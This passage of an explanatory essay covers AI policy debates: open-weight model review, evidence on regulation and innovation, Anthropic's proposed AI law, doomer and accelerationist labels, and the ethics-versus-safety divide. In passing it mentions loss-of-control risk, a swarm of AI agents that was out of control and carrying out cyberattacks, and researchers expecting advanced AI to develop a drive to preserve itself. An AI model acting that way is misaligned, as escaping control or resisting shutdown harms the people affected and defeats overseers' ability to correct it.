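Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how open each model should be by assessing its risks, and releasing models more openly if their developers can show they are safe. They found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times as large as others, so a single rule for all open models would make little sense. American policy may be moving away from this risk-based approach. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, it leaves out the models for which a review before release matters most, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

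### Does regulation cost innovation?

A government that required such reviews would face the objection that rules hold back progress. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, US Vice President JD Vance told the European Union at an AI summit in early 2025 that it was "late to the race" because its digital regulations had stifled technology.

People who argue about regulation and innovation may be claiming that regulation always reduces innovation, that it never does, or that the effect depends on the rule. The first two claims are contraries, so both can be false, and a single clear counterexample would refute either one.

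People who claim that regulation always hinders innovation usually cite Europe's lack of technology giants. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that the gap is large. European companies account for less than 4 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73 per cent. But she attributes the gap mainly to four causes other than regulation. Europe's digital market is still divided along national lines, its capital markets are too small to finance fast-growing companies, its bankruptcy laws punish failure, and it does little to attract foreign talent.

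This is a good answer to anyone who blames regulation for the whole gap, but it does not show that regulation had no effect. A start-up can suffer from a shortage of capital and from compliance costs at once. Bradford concedes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was hardest on small companies.

Bradford also argues that rules can help innovation. They can build trust, which makes customers more willing to use a product, and she quotes Microsoft making this argument for privacy law in the United States. Rules can also reduce uncertainty, for example through the "regulatory sandboxes" in the EU's AI Act, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision before selling them. And a law that requires safer products creates demand for them, so the first company to make one can gain a lead.

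Bradford's example of a company profiting from privacy is weaker. In 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them, which cost Meta billions of dollars while Apple's own advertising revenue rose. But she describes this as partly a business strategy, so the example is better evidence that privacy can sell than that a law was needed to make it sell.

The idea that strict rules can lead companies to innovate is known as the Porter hypothesis, after the economist Michael Porter, who proposed it for environmental regulation in 1991. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, distinguish three versions. On the narrow version, rules only change the direction of innovation. On the weak version, they bring about some innovation that would not otherwise have happened. On the strong version, companies become more productive overall. Meyers and de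 Streel find reasonable evidence for the narrow and weak versions but call the strong one controversial. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of their project, as were several public regulators.)

They also give a case that makes "always" doubtful. The EU required mobile networks to use a single standard, GSM, while the United States let several compete. Nokia and Ericsson, which had helped develop GSM, became world leaders in network equipment in the 1990s. However, one success does not show that governments are good at choosing standards, and a common radio standard is very different from a safety test.

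### Apps after Europe's privacy law

Other researchers have tried to measure how much regulation reduces innovation. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2 per cent.

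Bradford objects that some of the lost apps were probably copies of others, so fewer apps need not mean less innovation. But Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps that became popular fell by nearly as much as the total, which partly answers this objection. Since developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, a law that discourages weak ideas will discourage some good ones too. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 per cent of the benefit they get from apps, a figure that excludes the value of better privacy.

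It is hard to know how much of this GDPR caused. The law applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so the researchers had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, point out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop.

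This makes it hard to attribute the loss of a third of all apps to GDPR, and Google's stricter reviews might also explain some of the fall in new apps. But Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's clean-up does not explain those answers, and Kollnig and Binns accept that GDPR may have made some apps unviable. The law probably reduced the number of new products, but nobody has established by how much.

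### French companies with 49 employees

Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) used a better comparison in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and meet several other obligations. A company with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, and so not to develop a product that would make it grow.

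The researchers found a sharp dip in the share of innovating companies just below the threshold. They also found that companies generally innovated more when foreign demand for their exports increased, but those with just under 50 employees responded much less. This is stronger evidence than the dip alone, because companies of different sizes may differ in many other ways.

Aghion and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole economy using a model in which the rules act like a tax of about 2.6 per cent on profits. In that model, the rules reduce innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. These national estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but firms' behaviour near the threshold is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation never reduces innovation.

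These are labour rules, and they could affect AI companies quite differently. Even in France, the harm was confined to patents for incremental improvements, because a company that expects to pay the cost of crossing the 50-employee threshold prefers an invention big enough to take it well past that size. Meyers and de Streel cite research suggesting that GDPR did the opposite, discouraging radical innovation and shifting effort toward small improvements. The economists who studied France also caution that the French rules could still bring a net benefit if people value job security highly enough.

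The effect of regulation on innovation depends on the rule. Meyers and de Streel argue that a good rule addresses a problem the market will not solve and sets a demanding goal, but lets companies choose how to reach it. Companies must also have a workable alternative to what the rule forbids, or it will only raise their costs. The French evidence suggests that thresholds also deserve close attention.

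### The trade-offs in one proposed AI law

In 2024, Bradford thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about how AI regulation affects innovation. Meyers and de Streel do not measure the effect of the EU's AI Act, but they note that critics often accuse it of holding back European developers. One can still ask where the costs of a proposed law would fall.

Anthropic published a proposal for an American law in June 2026, a few months before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his principles for pacing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei acknowledges that regulation can make a technology less useful and discourage innovation. He says this is why Anthropic first supported laws that only required transparency, such as SB 53 in California. Nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. He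 now wants binding rules modelled on those for aircraft.

The provision with the clearest trade-off would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Blocking a safe model by mistake would deprive people of a useful product, and the possibility of a mistaken block could deter investors even if the government never used the power. Amodei would limit the power to these four risks and add protections against political favouritism, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

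Mandatory testing would cost time and money, though a respected test might reassure customers. It would apply only to models trained with computing power above a set threshold. This would spare small developers, but it could lead some companies to stay just below the threshold, as in France. Here, that may be part of a safety law's purpose, if the models below the threshold really are less dangerous. If private organizations did the testing, competition among them might produce better tests, or it might reward the most lenient tester.

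Two other provisions involve less conflict. Companies would have to protect their weights from theft, which they already have a strong commercial reason to do. They would also have to report safety incidents promptly. Reporting takes little work and lets other developers learn from what went wrong, although a company that fears bad publicity may put less effort into finding incidents.

Anthropic has a stake in AI regulation, since it can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor can. But while its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules for AI, he also thinks that medicines regulators, whose process typically takes seven or eight years, need reform so that they can approve AI-assisted discoveries faster. A choice between innovation and regulation leaves out this combination of views.

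The proposal also depends on how a company releases its model. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a dangerous release. The government could order a company to shut down an API, but it could not retrieve weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. Testing of an open-weight model would therefore have to finish before release.

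## Doomers and accelerationists, ethics and safety

"Doomer or accelerationist" divides people by their attitude to AI's future, and "ethics or safety" divides them by the harms they work on. Other pairs in the AI debate concern actions that a company or government can take, such as pausing, publishing a model's weights or passing a safety law.

### Where the two labels came from

In the 2000s, people on internet forums about the end of cheap oil used "doomer" for those who expected industrial society to collapse. In the AI debate, it means someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity or deprive it of control over its future. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in an increasingly tribal online debate.

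Some people use "doomer" for their own side. In *robo's Shortform*, on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, robo (2024) complains that AI doomers spent a decade trying to stop people building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, and that they considered it gauche to ask governments to make it illegal. If that is right, many of the people with the gloomiest expectations were not campaigning for a ban.

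"Accelerationist" began as a critic's term. Nick Land, who embraced the idea, traces it in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* to *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari recommended accelerating the market's upheavals. Benjamin Noys, the critic, named it some four decades later. Land describes a process that grows for its own sake, with mankind as its "temporary host, not its master".

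Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the more cheerful Silicon Valley version, an online movement that began in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes e/acc as a counterweight to AI safety and to wider public worry about the technology industry. The investor Marc Andreessen adopted the word "accelerationism" in a 2023 manifesto, which also called preventable deaths from delaying AI "a form of murder". Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, quotes the manifesto and uses "accelerationism" as an accusation.

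### Four questions under one label

Each of the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" combines answers to at least four questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how large the benefits of AI will be, how fast to develop it, and who should decide. Even if each question had only two answers, there would be sixteen combinations, and the two labels cover two of them.

People often express the risk as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates from 0 per cent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for producing these numbers and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of control or the collapse of civilization. The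 choice of definition can change the estimate a good deal. In 2023, Christiano gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but a 20 per cent chance that most people would die in that time.

Neither optimism nor fear about AI determines how fast a person thinks it should be developed. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) predicts "enormous technological progress" in a very short time and argues for slowing down for that reason, so that society can adapt. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several objections to a slowdown that someone afraid of AI could hold, including that safety work may be most effective just before someone builds the dangerous system.

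What "fast" and "slow" mean also depends on how quickly a person expects AI to progress by default. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, opponents of a 2026 open letter in favour of pacing want AI to go fast, but the future they imagine is "not all that fast". A signatory who expects a century of progress in five years might want to spread it over ten, and still hope for more change than an opponent who expects AI to develop like the internet.

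The same essay accepts that steering AI requires giving some group the means to steer it, and that this is a reason to worry. Someone can therefore oppose a slowdown because they distrust whoever would be in charge, even if they don't think AI is safe.

### People who fit neither label, or both

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive accelerationism" (d/acc) in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and to be more careful with the rest. Buterin thinks technology has done enormous good, but he also takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously and distrusts plans that would put one company or government in control. In 2025, he suggested that governments prepare a way to pause AI in an emergency by cutting the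 world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

The weak point of d/acc is that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, helps whichever side gets it first, so the order of release can matter as much as the technology.

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, uses the accelerationists' own goal to argue for pacing. The subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that hurrying loses more time through mistakes than it saves. Someone who wants the benefits of AI soon has a reason to accept some delay, since a disaster could lead to a ban that lasts much longer. A commenter on *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a half-joking post, likewise thinks e/acc would do better to accept a slowdown now and get more powerful AI later.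 But the argument works only if going slower prevents disasters. Supporting a slowdown also does not make Rao an ally of effective altruism, the movement best known for worrying about AI. He criticized its approach to safety in *EA Safety*, published four days after his case for pacing.

Some people who build AI are neither doomers nor accelerationists. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

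*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) replaces the single line with a two-axis chart. One axis measures how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other measures how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and professional habits. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same quadrant, because these critics rely mainly on slowing the technology down. The opposite quadrant contains people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

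Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the quadrant that is high on both axes, which they consider neglected. They use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask how to make drug testing faster.

The view of AI as normal technology is a real alternative, not a midpoint. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) includes a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between that view and the forecast *AI 2027*, which predicts superintelligence within years. But the chart has no axis for the probability of catastrophe or for who should decide. It puts an executive racing to build superintelligence beside a campaigner who wants to stop it, and most policy arguments are about how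 those two differ.

Doomers and accelerationists both assume that AI will suddenly become a superintelligence with goals of its own, an assumption other writers reject. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, traces predictions of both extinction and godlike abundance to 1990s science fiction about such a superintelligence. Someone who does not expect one has no place on the scale between doomers and accelerationists, like Govier's Green Party.

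### What AI researchers hope and fear

Many AI researchers have both high hopes and serious fears about AI, which suggests that "doomer" and "accelerationist" do not describe two real camps. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent (about a third of all respondents) still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Similarly, 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely good outcome. A person can consistently hold both views, just as a patient can expect an operation to succeed and still be very worried by a one-in-twenty chance of dying.

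Field's survey seems to support the opposite view. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn a misbehaving system off. Other respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes these as two polarized camps.

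The correlations between beliefs in Field's chart are weaker evidence of two opposing camps than they may seem. The chart links two beliefs when their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Before reading anything, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

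Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, since the least concerned respondents knew the fewest of its terms. But people who are already worried may also read more about the subject. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages, three about the dangers of technology and one ordinary news story, and opinions hardly changed whichever they read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of either explanation. The response rate was about 10 per cent and the safety researchers were recruited mostly through one fellowship, so the survey is more useful for suggesting which beliefs go together than for measuring how many experts hold them.

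### Answering the wrong opponent

Sorting many positions into two camps makes it easy to argue against someone by attributing another person's views to them. Lewiński calls this a collateral straw man. In his invented exchange between the Egyptian presidential candidates, Shafiq warns that more revolution will turn the country into a second Iran. Sabahy replies that removing the old regime need not lead to an Islamic republic. Shafiq then accuses Sabahy of having just said that Egyptians crave an Islamic order, but Morsi said that. Shafiq reports the statement fairly but attributes it to the wrong opponent, whereas an ordinary straw man distorts what an opponent said.

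Someone who answers Amodei's pacing proposal by arguing against a worldwide halt makes the same mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt, and the objections to it may be good, but Amodei rejects it too. Answering Buterin by quoting Andreessen's manifesto repeats the mistake.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects opponents of pacing to misstate what its supporters want. He partly blames the supporters, because nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. Critics therefore have to guess at the details. Supporters could prevent some of these mistakes by saying who would slow down, by how much, and who would enforce it.

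### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Research on AI ethics mostly concerns harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, while research on AI safety mostly concerns loss of control and catastrophic misuse. The best-known clash between the two fields followed the 2023 pause letter, which cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but said it dwelt on hypothetical future minds and ignored how companies exploit workers, take people's data and concentrate power.

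Similar complaints are still common. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start and that scientists who speak of thinking machines exploit their audience's familiarity with science fiction. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, as they have about once a year since the pause letter. Sinha also writes that such language misdirects public concern.

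People who make this complaint may mean that the two topics exclude each other, that they compete for attention and money, or that the research communities are divided. These claims need different evidence.

Concerns about ethics and safety do not exclude each other. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) writes that the AI risk worth worrying about "isn't a rogue superintelligence" but cheap hacking of fragile infrastructure, along with a few companies using fear to lock everyone else out. He could be right about which danger is greater, but hacking is not evidence against the possibility of a rogue system. The swarm of agents that alarmed Amodei involved both dangers, since it was out of control and was carrying out cyberattacks. Hyams says he is deeply concerned about existential risks and has "equally urgent" concerns about jobs, children, disinformation and inequality.

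Competition for attention is more plausible, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

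This is good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction pushes other worries out of people's minds. But participants can rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them. A foundation can't give the same million dollars to two projects, and a legislature can hold only so many hearings. The experiments don't measure competition for funding or legislative time, or the effect of years of headlines. Anthropic's proposed law shows how such competition might arise. The power to block a model would cover four catastrophic risks, but not discrimination. Whether that set back efforts against discrimination would depend on whether Congress would otherwise have passed a law against it, or no AI law at all.

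The division between the research communities is easier to measure. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations were within a single community, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two. Cooperation therefore depends on a few people. But specialists in most fields write mainly with one another, so the 80 per cent figure would be more informative if compared with the same figure for other fields, such as computer vision and robotics. The figure also does not show that the two communities' work is incompatible, or that either takes money from the other.

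### When present harms add up

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety. Most accounts of existential risk describe a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, which she calls decisive. An accumulative catastrophe instead builds up from smaller harms that weaken society and reinforce one another. Suppose fake videos make people distrust the news, automation leaves many of them poor and angry, and governments respond with more surveillance, which reduces trust further. A large cyberattack then cuts off the electricity. A healthy society would recover, but this one collapses because people no longer trust their government enough to cooperate.

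One of Field's respondents had much the same idea. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, this person said people think the risk comes from rogue AI when it could come from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk. The size of the overlap depends on whether harms reinforce one another. They may not, because societies adapt. People learn to distrust fake videos, for example, and governments pass laws.

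Merging the two agendas altogether is also open to objection, because a combined programme aimed at preventing catastrophe would rank present harms by how much they contributed to one. A hiring system that wrongly rejects disabled applicants might rank very low because it threatens nobody's survival, but it still wrongs those applicants. Researchers can share tools, such as outside testing and incident reports, without agreeing that present harms matter only as steps toward catastrophe.
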